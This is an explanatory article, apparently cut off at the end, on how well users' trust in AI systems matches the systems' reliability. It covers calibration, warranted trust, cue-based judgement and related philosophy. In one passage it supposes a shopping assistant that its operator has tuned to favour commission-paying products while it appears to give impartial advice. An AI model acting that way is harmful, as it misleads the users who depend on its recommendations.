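# Warranted and unwarranted trust in AI: what happens when users trust for the wrong reasons

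## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and to trust it the right amount?

Trust in an AI system is a user's willingness to depend on the system when the user stands to lose something if it fails. It is studied by psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They worry that some people follow systems that are often wrong, while others ignore systems that are usually right. Much of their research is therefore about how much trust a given system deserves and how users could come to trust it that much.

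*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the question of how much to trust a system to the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. In 1987, Muir published a model of how a user's trust in such an aid could come to match what the aid can do. John Lee and Katrina See brought the scattered research together in a 2004 review, and researchers still use their definitions. Research interest in the question rose steeply after 2012, as AI systems spread.

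### Trust, reliance and risk

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine or a person. They found that the most widely used definition was from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. The first definition treats trust as the attitude and the second treats it as the intention. Both therefore distinguish trust from reliance, which is the act of following the system's output or not following it.

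Other factors intervene between trusting a system and relying on it, so either can occur without the other. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts an automated controller and intends to use it, but has no time to engage it. Confidence in one's own skill can also prevent reliance. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite Lee and Moray's finding that operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so an expert may think well of a system and still not use it.

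Reliance without trust is just as common. A clerk whose employer orders him to enter the software's figure relies on the software whether or not he trusts it. Someone who lets an assistant choose a film also relies on it, but needs little trust because they have almost nothing to lose. A log of what users did is therefore a poor measure of how much they trusted the system. This difference matters in medicine. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)* examines people who take health questions to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. Because trust, reliance and self-confidence can differ in this setting, the study separately examines how confident people are that they can tell when relying on the model is appropriate.

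Some philosophers draw the line between trust and reliance differently. Annette Baier kept the word "reliance" for inanimate things. A person relies on a stool to hold their weight but does not feel betrayed if it breaks, because they never supposed that the stool meant them well. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, accept the point about stools but doubt that it carries over to AI, because people do attribute intentions to AI systems, rightly or wrongly. This dispute is about which objects a person can trust, and it does not affect the distinction between trust as a willingness and reliance as an act.

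On almost every account, trust requires risk. Jacovi and colleagues say the user must regard some outcome as undesirable, and as possible but not certain. Their example is a loan officer who uses an AI credit score. A wrong score may lead to a loan that the borrower never repays, and the officer has to understand that the score could be wrong before the question of trusting it arises. The applicant faces a different risk, which is being refused or charged a higher interest rate than they deserve. Peters and Visser, following Mayer and his co-authors, call the state of a person who perceives no risk "confidence" rather than trust.

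Asking participants in an experiment whether they trust a system measures very little if they already know the answer or lose nothing when the system errs. Jacovi and colleagues took seven datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language models and sorted them by how much work each task demands of a person and how serious an error would be. Trust was a meaningful question for only two or three of the seven. The count is rough because they used text length as a stand-in for effort, but it is a reason to look at the stakes before believing any reported level of trust.

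### Trust to do what?

The question "Do you trust this system?" is incomplete because a person can trust a system with one task and not with another. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, trusts his word processor with simple documents but is equally sure that it will crash on a long one full of high-resolution images.

Jacovi and colleagues handle such cases by borrowing the idea of a contract from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A contract here is any behaviour the user counts on, written down or not. Trusting a system means believing that it can keep to a particular contract and accepting the risk of acting on that belief. The contract might be that the system gives correct answers, keeps the user's questions private, or does not treat applicants differently by race, and a person can trust the same system to keep one of these contracts but not the others.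 A contract also applies only under certain conditions. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with unusual features, so trust in its diagnoses has to be limited to certain kinds of sample.

Even the contract of correctness involves more than overall accuracy. Suppose a credit-scoring model faces a two-way choice and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows the user that the model is right far more often for some groups of applicants than for others, the user can anticipate where it will be right, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness concerns the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones, and whether the user has access to those patterns.

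A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Reliability is a narrower concept, meaning how often the system does what the user counts on it to do in a given kind of task. The two are nearly the same for plain factual questions, but they differ when aims or honesty matter. A shopping assistant that finds a working product for 95 shoppers in 100 is reliable at that task. If its operator has also tuned it to favour products that pay a commission, however, it is not trustworthy as a source of impartial advice. The aims in this case are the operator's. Jacovi and colleagues hold that an AI system has no real intent of its own, and that the developer's intent takes effect through the contracts the system can keep.

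A user's trust in an AI system doesn't always match the system's trustworthiness. Some users won't trust even the most trustworthy model, and people often trust an untrustworthy one. Peters and Visser list other factors that affect trust, including the user's expertise, personality and culture, the complexity of the task and the perceived risk.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust means trusting a system more than its reliability supports, and under-trust means trusting it less. Lee and See call under-trust "distrust", a word that other authors reserve for an active belief that the system will fail. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations (2025)* keeps Lee and See's scheme but changes the label to "undertrust". Over-trust tends to produce misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, while under-trust tends to produce disuse, which is the rejection of automation that would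 have helped. The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 article on how people use automation and are still used.

The standard cases come from transport and industry. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See pair this case with that of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. A recent case of misuse is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted fictitious legal authorities generated by an AI system.

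Disuse attracts fewer headlines than misuse because missed benefits are less visible than accidents. It is still a loss, and it complicates the obvious remedy for misuse, which is to warn users. Warnings that lower trust across the board may not help people decide when to rely on a system, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* points out that they may make people avoid it altogether. The goal should be trust that matches how reliable the system is, which requires some way of measuring the match.

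### Three tests of fit

Lee and See proposed three.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. A driver is well calibrated if they expect a navigation system to find the fastest route nine times in ten and it does.

Resolution is how much trust differs between cases where reliability differs. If one translation program is right 95% of the time and another 60%, an editor whose trust in them is 80% and 78% has poor resolution, because her trust differs by only 2 points while their reliability differs by 35.

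Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. An accountant who trusts a program's arithmetic but not its reading of handwritten receipts shows functional specificity, and a driver who trusts lane-keeping less once snow covers the road markings shows temporal specificity.

An example shows how the three differ. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. Its user cannot check most of the answers and does not know in advance which 20 are wrong.

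A user in that position is plausible. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them, and went on without doing either in the rest. Although 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The figures show that most answers offer little that a reader could inspect on the spot. They do not measure how much people check in total, because the records omit clicks on sources, searches outside the chat, and answers to which nobody replied.

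Suppose the user has 80% trust in each of the 100 answers. This trust is well calibrated, since 80% of the answers are correct. But it has no resolution, because the user trusts the 20 wrong answers as much as the 80 right ones, so it does not help the user decide which answers to act on.

Now suppose 50 of the questions are about history and 50 are about tax, and the assistant gets 48 of the history questions and 32 of the tax questions right. Its reliability is 96% on history and 64% on tax, which still averages 80%.

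| User's trust in history answers | User's trust in tax answers | Average trust | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Right overall; no resolution between subjects |
| 82% | 78% | 80% | Right overall; poor resolution, 14 points off in each subject |
| 96% | 64% | 80% | Right overall and in each subject; good resolution between subjects |

All three users would pass a test that compared average trust with average reliability. The user in the second row shows some functional specificity because she treats tax differently, but her trust changes by 4 points where reliability changes by 32. The user in the last row does much better, but within tax he still trusts the 18 wrong answers as much as the 32 right ones. He could improve on that only by using some further sign that tracks whether each answer is correct.

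### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

All three tests compare trust with what the system can do. None of them asks where the trust came from.

Suppose two people in the 100-question example both arrive at 80% trust. One looked up 20 of the assistant's earlier answers and found 16 correct. The other looked up nothing and settled on 80% because the assistant writes in a confident tone. Both are calibrated, because calibration depends only on the level of trust. Whether their trust is warranted depends on what caused it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust. By that standard, the first person's trust is warranted, but the second person's is not unless the assistant's tone depends on how good its answers are.

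Many authors use "calibrated trust" and "warranted trust" interchangeably. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, write that trust needs to be "calibrated" or "warranted" and define both as how well trust matches the system's true capabilities, although they later sort methods of calibrating trust into warranted and unwarranted ones. Jacovi and colleagues also note that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust. In the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, "calibrated trust" was the most frequent of the related terms, with 16 uses against 6 for "warranted trust". Their table of definitions gives two for warranted trust. One requires the system's actual capabilities to match those its user perceives, which concerns the level of trust. The other is the causal definition from Jacovi and colleagues.

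The loose usage does little harm when the system's good performance is the reason a user's trust matches its reliability. When the match has another cause, the user's trust is appropriate under one definition but not under the other. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of user by comparing only average trust with average reliability.

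## What makes trust warranted and not merely lucky?

Jacovi and colleagues proposed a causal definition in which trust is warranted if changing the model's ability to keep a contract could, at least in theory, change the trust. Similarly, distrust is warranted when the model's inability to keep the contract causes it.

On what philosophers call an interventionist view, one thing causes another if changing the first alone would change the second. A falling barometer goes with approaching rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. Similarly, trust and capability may rise and fall together across a hundred products without one causing the other. Testing whether capability causes trust requires changing capability alone and seeing whether trust changes.

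Trust can therefore be unwarranted even when the model is good and won't let the user down, if the model's quality is not why the user trusted it. Warranted trust doesn't protect users from every error either, since a model that is right 95 times in 100 is still wrong 5 times. A University of Cambridge lecture on trust similarly argues that trust in people comes without guarantees, so we inevitably misplace it sometimes, and that we don't need trust where we have proof.

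### A good interface and a good model

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a person who uses an AI model through a visual interface and trusts it to make correct predictions. A company with a large budget can afford both good designers and a good model, so good interfaces and good models tend to occur together, although neither causes the other.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 products with polished interfaces contain a good model, compared with 40 of every 100 with plain ones. A buyer who trusts products because their interfaces are polished will be right 80% of the time. But if a maker replaced the model in one of these products with a worse one and kept the interface, the buyer would trust it as much as before. The buyer's trust is therefore unwarranted for all 100 polished products, including the 80 that contain a good model. A second buyer, who trusts the same products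 because they perform well, would lose trust after the replacement.

Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and co-authors in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. They also caution that when researchers ask users to predict what a model will do with a given input, as they sometimes do, good predictions do not prove that the user's trust is warranted. The user may be relying on something, such as the interface, that accompanies good performance in the experiment but may not elsewhere.

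### Reasoning and track record

Jacovi and colleagues recognise two sources of warranted trust, and compare both with trust in a doctor. Intrinsic trust comes from the reasoning process, as when a patient trusts a doctor who supports her claims with respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses.

Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the model really reaches its decisions, and that this process match the user's existing ideas of good reasoning. A small decision tree, which sorts cases through a short series of questions, is easy to follow. But a layperson who doesn't know how an expert would approach the task can't tell whether the tree contains the right questions, so reading it gives them no intrinsic trust. The ideas a user needs can be modest, however. Someone may know only that the number of commas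 in a document should not affect how a program classifies it, and learning that the program ignores commas then gives them some reason to trust it. Similarly, the patient doesn't have to understand the doctor's studies, as long as the studies are respectable and support what she says.

These conditions are hard to meet with a chatbot. An explanation of an answer can support intrinsic trust only if it describes the process that produced the answer, and a citation helps only if the study exists and supports the claim. Most users see only the explanation or the citation.

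Extrinsic trust depends on the evaluation as well as the model. An evaluation is trustworthy if only models that can keep the contract can pass it. Jacovi and colleagues list three kinds of evaluation. An expert can vouch for the model, but the user needs to know whether the expert is trustworthy. Records of the model in everyday use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases they contain, and they often lack correct answers to compare with. A test set has correct answers and can target one particular contract, such as equal performance for people of different races, but its cases may not resemble the ones users bring.

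Any evaluation that uses data also assumes that the data are correct and representative, that the world has not changed much since they were collected, and that the score measures what the user cares about. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the last assumption is especially difficult to meet for fairness, which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once.

The user who looked up 20 answers has extrinsic trust based on a small test set of her own. Jacovi and colleagues would also call it extrinsic trust when someone trusts a doctor because she graduated from an institute known for its rigorous examinations. That is close to trusting a reputation, which other researchers regard as a source of unwarranted trust.

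### Changing the system, then changing the cue

Asking people how much they trust a model does not show whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change its real capability, by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle that always gives the right answer.
3. Measure trust again.

If an experimenter changes how trustworthy a model is and keeps everything else the same, the amount by which users' trust changes indicates how far it was warranted. If she also redesigns the screen, the redesign may have caused the change. If she announces that the model has become worse, users' trust may change only because they believe the announcement.

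In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues described methods of this kind as underdeveloped. They knew of two experiments that had found unwarranted trust, one by Kaur and co-authors and the other by Smith-Renner and co-authors. Kaur's study showed that even data scientists were susceptible to it, despite knowing some of the mathematics behind the models.

Experimenters can also test whether trust is warranted by changing a cue, such as the design of the screen, while leaving the model's capability alone. Any change in trust must then come from the cue. Wischnewski and colleagues found studies of how a system's reputation or human likeness affects trust. They classify the resulting trust as unwarranted because neither factor makes a system more reliable.

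An experimenter can run both tests at once with four groups. Suppose 400 people each use one of four versions of an assistant and then estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely its next answer is to be right. Two versions are right 80% of the time and two are right 50% of the time. One version in each pair looks plain and the other looks polished. The figures below are invented.

| | Mean trust, plain | Mean trust, polished | Effect of polish |
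|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (80% right) | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| Unreliable (50% right) | 58 | 76 | 18 |
| Effect of reliability | 4 | 4 | |

A 30-point difference in reliability changes trust by 4 points, while polish changes it by 18. People who use the reliable, polished version trust it at 80, which matches its 80% accuracy only by coincidence. People trust the unreliable polished version 26 points too much and the reliable plain version 18 points too little.

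An effect as small as 4 points is also hard to detect. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of reliability runs from about 0 to 8. With 25 people in each group, it runs from about −4 to 12, so the experimenter could not tell whether reliability had any effect. The effect of polish would be easy to detect even in the smaller study.

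It also matters how the two causes combine. Suppose mean trust had been 64 and 56 for the plain versions and 78 for both polished ones. On average, reliability would still move trust by 4 points and polish by 18. But reliability would move trust by 8 points among people with the plain versions and not at all among people with the polished ones. Polish would both raise trust and stop people from noticing how reliable the assistant was.

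### How large a change must the user notice?

Almost any trust counts as warranted if we take the definition literally. It requires only that changing the model can change the buyer's trust, and even the buyer who went by the interface would lose trust if the company replaced its model with one that produced gibberish. Jacovi and colleagues admit that treating warranted trust as a yes-or-no state is unrealistic because trust comes in degrees, and their test measures an amount. A more useful standard compares the smallest loss of capability that would lower a user's trust with the smallest loss that would matter to them.

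The user who checked 20 answers and found 16 correct would have had less than a 1% chance of finding at least that many if the assistant were right only half the time. The chance would have been 41% if it were right 75% of the time, and 63% if it were right 80% of the time. Her check would therefore probably expose a very poor assistant, but it can't reliably distinguish a good one from one that is slightly worse. She may not need more evidence to use the assistant for pub-quiz questions, but she may need far more to rely on it for drug doses.

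Experiments show that people respond to a system's reliability, though often not enough. Wischnewski and colleagues report that participants generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones. In some studies, however, they over-trusted unreliable systems and under-trusted reliable ones, as in the first column of the invented table. In another study, participants who were given false information about a system's reliability soon disregarded it and relied on the performance they could observe, so people can learn from a system's errors if they see them.

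The direction of the change also affects the result. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, users rated a system that fell from perfect reliability to 80% as less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout. When reliability rose, users' ratings did not rise to match. An experimenter who handicaps a model may therefore conclude that people's trust was largely warranted, but would conclude that little of it was after improving the same model. Timing matters too, because the most recent events influence trust the most. A sound version of the three-step test would need changes in both directions and of several sizes, with more than one measurement afterwards.

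The definition doesn't specify how soon trust must respond to a change in the AI's capability. The user who checked 20 answers in January trusted the assistant because of what it could do then. If the company replaces the model in February and she never checks again, the new model's capability has no influence on her trust. Her trust was warranted in January but no longer is, although nothing about her has changed.

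### Trust with several causes

People usually trust a system for more than one reason, and the results in the invented table don't show what share of their trust is warranted. Adding the two effects gives 22 points, of which 4, or 18%, would count as warranted, but this share depends on the experimenter's choices. If the gap in reliability had been 60 points instead of 30, and trust had responded in proportion, the share would have been 8 points out of 26, or 31%. The calculation also ignores the 58 points of trust that people have in the plain, unreliable version. Some of these may come from a general willingness to trust machines, which neither test measures.

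Trust can also have a backup cause. Imagine a manager who approves a program because it did well in his company's tests. Had it done badly, he would have dismissed the tests as unfair and approved it anyway, because he likes the salesman. The good results did persuade him, so in one sense the program's capability caused his trust. But his trust would not change if the program got worse, so it would count as unwarranted under the three-step test. That seems right if the definition is meant to identify people who would go on trusting a bad system.

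Trust based on a cue can be warranted if the cue depends on how capable the assistant is. Suppose an assistant displays a confidence figure computed from how often it has been right on similar questions. If the assistant gets worse at a type of question, the figure falls, and so does the trust of a user who relies on it, without that user having to check any answers. If an assistant instead writes every answer in the same assured tone, a user who relies on that tone has unwarranted trust, because the tone stays the same when the assistant gets worse.

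### When a human manner is part of the contract

Wischnewski and colleagues mention a difficulty with classifying trust in a human-like appearance as unwarranted. They concede that such trust becomes warranted if the contract includes the appearance, because warranted trust is relative to a contract.

This concession is correct, but its consequences are limited. Someone practising Spanish with a chatbot may trust it to talk in a natural, human way. Its manner is then what she trusts it to provide, and her trust should fall if it becomes stilted. She may also trust it to correct her grammar. This is a second contract, and a natural manner is no evidence that the chatbot can fulfil it. Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in AI should make the contract explicit. If the learner says only that she "trusts the chatbot", it is easy to treat a good reason for the first kind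 of trust as a reason for the second.

A harder problem is who decides what a contract contains. If developers decide, they could make a poor product trustworthy by promising very little. The philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, raise this problem for Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness, which is where the idea of a contract comes from. Hawley holds that trustworthy people avoid making commitments they don't fulfil. Simion and Kelp consider a version for AI in which a system's commitments come from its design. They imagine a cancer-detection system whose flawed design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. The system does everything its design requires, so on this version it is as trustworthy as a system that can recognise them. The same would be true even if its design included an instruction to crash whenever such a tumour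 appeared.

A defender of the account might reply that any cancer-detection system has extra commitments because of the kind of thing it is, just as a person takes on commitments by accepting a job. Simion and Kelp answer that the extra commitments would have to come from a design plan, and that particular products have design plans but the general kind does not.

They argue that obligations come from functions instead. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so successfully, which helps explain why hearts still exist. A heart that fails to beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning, whatever anyone intended. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to meet the obligations its function gives it. A cancer detector that misses simple tumours is therefore untrustworthy even if it conforms to its specification. The account suits systems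 with one clear job. It is less help with a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for so many things that its function may not settle whether it is obliged to give them sound medical advice.

### Good reasons and good luck

Philosophers have mostly studied trust between people, and many of them use "warranted" more broadly than Jacovi and colleagues do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, it can mean that trust is justified, which means it is rational, for instance because the person who trusts has good evidence. It can also mean that trust is well-grounded, which means the trusted person is in fact trustworthy. A family that hires a dishonest nanny because of expertly forged references has justified trust that is not well-grounded. If a patient picks a surgeon by throwing a dart at a list and happens to hit a good one, the patient's trust is well-grounded but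 not justified.

Other accounts focus on the match between trust and trustworthiness. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls for "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy", rather than simply more trust. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Simion and Kelp cite her work for a similar claim, that in the best cases trust matches trustworthiness. But the dart-thrower's trust also matches trustworthiness, so a match alone can't exclude luck. O'Neill also wants people to place and refuse trust "intelligently", which is a stricter condition because it requires some judgement of how trustworthy others are.

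Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be aware of what makes their trust rational. Russell Hardin thought a rational person makes a rough estimate of how trustworthy someone is and revises it as evidence arrives. Critics reply that people pick up on many subtle signs, such as body language, without being able to list them. Some of these critics hold that trust is rational if a reliable process produces and sustains it, even if the person doesn't know the process is reliable. The Stanford entry gives a serious objection to this view, which is that someone who makes themselves very vulnerable to another person ought to be able to give reasons for doing so.

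The reliable-process view and the causal definition both judge trust by where it comes from, but the causal definition requires more. On the reliable-process view, trust is warranted if it comes from a process that usually leads to the right result, and "trust products with polished interfaces" may well be such a process. Jacovi and colleagues require that the capability of this particular model affect this particular user's trust. A rule about interfaces can be right 80% of the time without meeting that requirement.

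The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the account closest to the ordinary idea of luck. Trust is successful if the trusted party does what it was supposed to do, competent if it comes from a reliable ability to trust well, and apt if it succeeds because of that ability. Trust can be successful and competent without being apt. Suppose a user tests an assistant thoroughly, and overnight the company replaces the model with one that she has never tested but that happens to be just as good. Her trust is competent and successful, but her skill is not the reason it succeeds.

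The same article describes a long dispute among philosophers over whether we need independent evidence that a speaker is reliable, or may believe a speaker by default unless something counts against it. Several defenders of the default base it on social norms that lead speakers to tell the truth. If they are right, the default doesn't automatically extend to a chatbot, which hasn't grown up among people who blame liars, so its users would need some other reason to believe it.

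Jacovi and colleagues also contrast their definition with one they attribute to sociology, in which trust in a person is justified if the person did not betray it. Their example is someone who is able and willing to keep a promise but fails because they catch a cold. It is hard to say whether such a person was trustworthy, so sociologists go by the result. Jacovi and colleagues think AI avoids this problem because it has no real intent and its capabilities are well-defined. The claim about capabilities holds better for a credit-scoring model than for a chatbot that people use for thousands of untested tasks.

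### Different verdicts on one user

Suppose a freelancer uses a tax assistant with a polished interface. It is right 80% of the time, which is good enough for her purposes, and she expects it to be right that often. She has never checked an answer, but she has bought many programs and the polished ones usually worked well, so she expects the same of this one. In March the company replaces the model with a cheaper one that is right 50% of the time, and keeps the interface. She notices none of the resulting errors that year.

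| Standard | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust matches the assistant's reliability | Met | Not met |
| The assistant is in fact trustworthy (well-grounded trust) | Met | Not met |
| She has good reasons for her trust | Met, if her past purchases are good evidence | Still met |
| A reliable process produced her trust | Met, if polish and quality usually go together | Still met |
| The assistant's capability causes her trust | Not met | Not met |

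Only the causal standard reveals a problem in February, when her trust is still correct. By April her trust is no longer correct, but she still has the same reasons for it and no evidence against them. Annette Baier proposed a moral test that would also detect a problem in April. The test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is whether a relationship of trust would survive if one party knew what the other was relying on to maintain it. The freelancer's trust would hardly survive if she learned that the company was counting on the interface to hide a cheaper model.

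Her trust in February was unwarranted under the causal definition, even though she drew a sensible conclusion from the evidence she had, and a buyer with no time to test software could do much worse. The definition concerns whether a change in the assistant would affect her trust, not how well she reasoned, and better reasoning about interfaces would not help with that. She would need some evidence of how the assistant actually performs, which she could get by checking a few answers each month or reading the results of an independent test that someone repeats whenever the model changes.

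## How do users judge reliability that they cannot see?

The freelancer with the tax assistant could not observe its reliability directly, and neither can anyone else. Reliability is a rate over many answers, most of which any one user will never see, so users have to infer it from cues. A cue is anything they can observe and take as a sign of trustworthiness, such as an answer's tone, a company's logo, a published test score or a mistake they caught. Users differ in which cues they notice and how much weight they give them.

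### The lens model

In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik described cues as a lens through which people judge things they can't observe directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan estimating the heights of skyscrapers. She can't measure them, but she can count their floors, compare them with nearby buildings and recall the height of the building she lives in. Each cue has a validity, which is how closely it correlates with true height, and a weight, which is how much it influences her estimate. She will estimate well if she gives the most weight to the most valid cues.

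Since 1964, researchers have analysed such judgements with an equation that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, applied to five decades of studies. It compares two formulas based on the same cues. One formula predicts the true values, and the other predicts what the person will judge them to be. Without a final term for anything the two formulas miss, the equation is:

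accuracy = G × Re × Rs

- Accuracy is the correlation between the person's judgements and the true values. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
- Re is how well the cues predict the true values when someone gives them the best possible weights.
- Rs is how consistently the person applies her own weights. Someone who sees the same cues on Monday and Friday and reaches different judgements has a low Rs.
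- G is how well her weights match the right ones. Formally, it is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas.

The omitted term matters when a person uses a cue the researcher didn't record, or combines cues in a way that a weighted sum can't capture.

Suppose a user judges the reliability of many AI assistants, with an Re of 0.8 and an Rs of 0.9. If her G is 0.9, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. If her G is 0.2, her accuracy is only about 0.14, so her judgements hardly follow reliability, even though she has the same good cues and is equally consistent. Perfect consistency would raise her accuracy only to 0.16.

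Ordinary behaviour can produce a G of 0.2. Suppose there are only two cues, how many of an assistant's citations lead to real sources and how polished its prose is. The cues are uncorrelated with each other, and only the citations are correlated with reliability. A user who gives citations twice as much weight as polish has a G of about 0.9, while one who gives polish five times as much weight as citations has a G of about 0.2.

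Accuracy here is a correlation, so it is closer to resolution than to calibration. A user whose estimates are all exactly 20 points too high still has an accuracy of 1.

Most people score above 0.14 for accuracy in the tasks psychologists have studied. Karelaia and Hogarth averaged the results from 259 settings in 78 papers on human judgement in general. The mean values were 0.81 for G, 0.80 for Rs and 0.79 for Re, and mean accuracy was 0.55. But people matched the right weights less well when they had more cues. Mean G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. A chatbot's answer easily offers more than three, including its tone, length, layout, citations and brand.

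Across these settings, people applied their rules about as consistently when the cues predicted the outcome poorly as when they predicted it well. A user's consistency in judging AI systems is therefore not evidence that her cues predict reliability.

### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adapts the lens model to AI. Its Trustworthiness Assessment Model separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness depends partly on the user's own standards and circumstances. Suppose two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both require a skin-cancer detector to be 90% accurate. If the detector is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the person with light skin, though both people may see the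 same advertisement and overall accuracy figure.

A user can judge a system accurately only if relevant cues exist and are available to her, and she detects them and uses them properly. Schlicker and colleagues take these four conditions from psychologist David Funder's work on how people judge one another's personalities.

A cue is relevant if it correlates with actual trustworthiness. Performance on the task is highly relevant, while brand popularity is less so. A human-like manner may not be relevant at all, because designers can add one regardless of what the system can do. Users who see only irrelevant cues can't judge the system accurately, even if they study those cues carefully.

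Users could learn a lot about where a model will fail from the quality of its training data, but they often have no access to this information. Some developers publish a "model card", a document that describes a model's purpose, data, tests and possible biases. Without this kind of information, users may have little more than the interface to judge by.

Available information helps only the users who notice it. A developer may put the test results behind a faint link that few people click. Time pressure, mood, limited attention and personal priorities also affect what people notice. For example, someone who worries about privacy may read the terms of service that another user accepts unread. Users who miss a relevant cue may rely on a more conspicuous one instead.

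Finally, users can notice a relevant cue and give it the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences influenced laypeople more than the results of large-scale testing. This is risky because a short run of good answers is weak evidence. An assistant that is right 70% of the time will answer all five of five independent questions correctly for about one user in six. An error at the start of someone's experience with a system can also count for more than the same error later. Users who know little about the task or the technology may also treat a familiar logo or a well-made interface as a sign of accuracy.

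In the lens equation, relevance and availability determine Re, while detection and use determine G and Rs. Better information therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement. Suppose a company publishes test results that raise Re from 0.4 to 0.8, but a user never looks at them. Her judgements don't change, so they are no more accurate than before. Her G must fall by half, because the right weights now include a cue she ignores.

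Schlicker and colleagues offer the model as a conceptual proposal and have not tested it as a whole. Evidence for its parts comes from separate studies of people using different kinds of system. The model is still useful for diagnosis because the failures it identifies need different remedies. Publishing more data won't help users who misread the data they already have, and training users won't help if the relevant data are secret.

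### Careful scrutiny and rules of thumb

Users may also process the same cue in different ways. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) present a model called MATCH, in which cues can lead to trust by two routes. On the systematic route, a user examines the information closely and reasons about what it shows, while on the heuristic route she applies a rule of thumb, such as "experts approved it, so it must be good".

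The distinction comes from older research on persuasion, which found that people tend to fall back on rules of thumb when they lack the motivation or ability to examine something closely. A user may be unable to check an answer because she knows little about AI or the subject, or because she is busy with something else. She may lack the motivation if the answer isn't worth the effort of checking. People may then go by appearance. When the researcher B. J. Fogg surveyed 2,500 people about how they judged whether to trust a website, they mentioned the look of its design more often than anything else.

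Liao and Sundar list several rules of thumb that people apply to AI. Some people believe that machines are generally more reliable than humans. Others assume that a system able to explain itself must be capable, without considering what the explanation says. People may also associate numerical explanations with intelligence. An explanation intended for careful readers may therefore mislead people who notice only that it exists. Liao and Sundar cite studies in which explanations were less helpful, or even harmful, to people who were new to AI or working under mental strain.

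Rules of thumb are sometimes reasonable, however. Nobody can scrutinise everything, and some rules are well founded because they usually lead to the right judgement. Designers can also make a rule better founded. People tend to anchor their opinion of a system on their first encounter, so Liao and Sundar suggest showing new users how well it performs. A developer could similarly teach users that a score above a certain threshold is acceptable, and give them the evidence for that threshold.

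Liao and Sundar therefore think a cue has a good chance of producing well-calibrated trust if users are able and willing to examine it or if it doesn't trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. They add that the cue must be relevant and that the developer must use it truthfully. These conditions are necessary because even a careful reader can be misled by an explanation that doesn't describe how the assistant reached its answer.

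A well-founded rule doesn't guarantee warranted trust either, as the example of polished interfaces showed. "Trust products that score well in a test repeated after every update" is just as easy to follow as a rule about interfaces, but it makes trust depend on how the model performs.

### Why experience may not correct a wrong cue

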